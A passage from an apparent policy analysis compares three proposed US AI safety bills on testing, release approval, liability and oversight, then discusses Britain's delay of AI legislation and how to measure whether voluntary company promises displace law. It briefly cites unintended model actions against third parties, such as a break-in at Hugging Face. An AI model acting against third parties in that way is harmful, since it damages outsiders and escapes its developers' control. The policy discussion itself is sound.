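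| | Company practice, December 2026 | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | The company, and outsiders it chooses | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What a model must satisfy | The company's own framework | No binding federal safety standards | The conditions for a licence | Safety standards set by the government |
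| Who can stop a release | The company | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Limits on pace | Occasional pauses and delays | None directly | None directly | Limits on growth in capabilities, if the regulator orders them |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to current practice. A company that already hires capable outside evaluators might not have to change its testing much, but it could no longer overrule a bad result if the government decided to block the model. The MONITOR Act would make the administration's voluntary reviews mandatory. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising the government's existing approach. In that case, the voluntary reviews would serve as a trial for the law, though the president who created them may not want it passed.

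The SAFE AI Act would give the government the job of embedded evaluators, an idea Anthropic adopted in September. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. Its regulator could require companies to keep meaningful human oversight of AI research, and so could in effect ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. No company had voluntarily accepted similar liability.

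*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) appeared on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei published his five principles. So the sponsors did not wait for Anthropic's list, although they could have drawn on Amodei's September essay.

Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version of the FRONTIER Act. Timing is also a problem. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Until then, the public would depend largely on state laws and the companies' own promises, so even a strong law would need voluntary measures at first.

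None of the three would override stronger state laws. Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to suspend state AI laws for ten years. Company promises became more ambitious over the same period. If those promises simply delayed public rules, we would expect lawmakers to have become less supportive of regulation as the promises grew. But the summer's incidents probably explain both changes, since they frightened the public and gave companies a reason to promise more.

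### Britain waits for other countries

Britain has as much experience with voluntary AI agreements as any country. It hosted the Bletchley Park summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul, and its AI institute tests models with the companies' permission. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. This policy treated company promises as preparation for public rules, but the government has not made the agreements binding.

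*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants international principles before a dedicated British bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

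Waiting for other countries has some advantages for Britain, which has a small share of the AI market. If its rules were much stricter than American ones, a developer might release its models later in Britain or stop giving the institute early access. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. These motives have little to do with how well companies have behaved.

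Voluntary access may still have made it easier for ministers to delay a law. They can say that an institute tests the newest models, and a bill might put that cooperation at risk. If companies had refused all testing, the gap in Britain's oversight would have been much more obvious. So voluntary measures seem to be taking the place of a law in Britain, but it is hard to tell how much they have delayed one.

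### What is missing is a comparison

To measure how the promises affect legislation, a researcher would want to compare similar legislatures with and without published safety frameworks. Nobody can do this, because most of the promises are global and legislators in Sacramento, Brussels, London and Washington could all read the same frameworks. The frameworks alone can't explain why those legislators then acted so differently, and local politics clearly mattered a great deal. But the frameworks might still have sped up or slowed down legislation in all four places, and comparing the four would not reveal that.

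Comparing bills on subjects the accord covers with bills on subjects it omits would be more useful. The accord covers internal controls, outside audits and board committees, but it doesn't make companies pay for the harm their models do. If it is displacing law, bills on audits should stall in the next Congress while equally popular bills on liability advance. If it is helping to prepare law, audit bills should advance first, because legislators will have a working example. So far, there is no sign that the accord has stopped legislators from proposing audits, since all three December bills provide for outside or government evaluation. But introducing a bill is easy, and votes will be a better test.

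Drafts, letters from lobbyists and notes of meetings might also show whether a legislator removed a provision because companies had promised to deal with the problem themselves. Researchers might get some of these records through state public records laws, but those laws generally don't cover the files of members of Congress.
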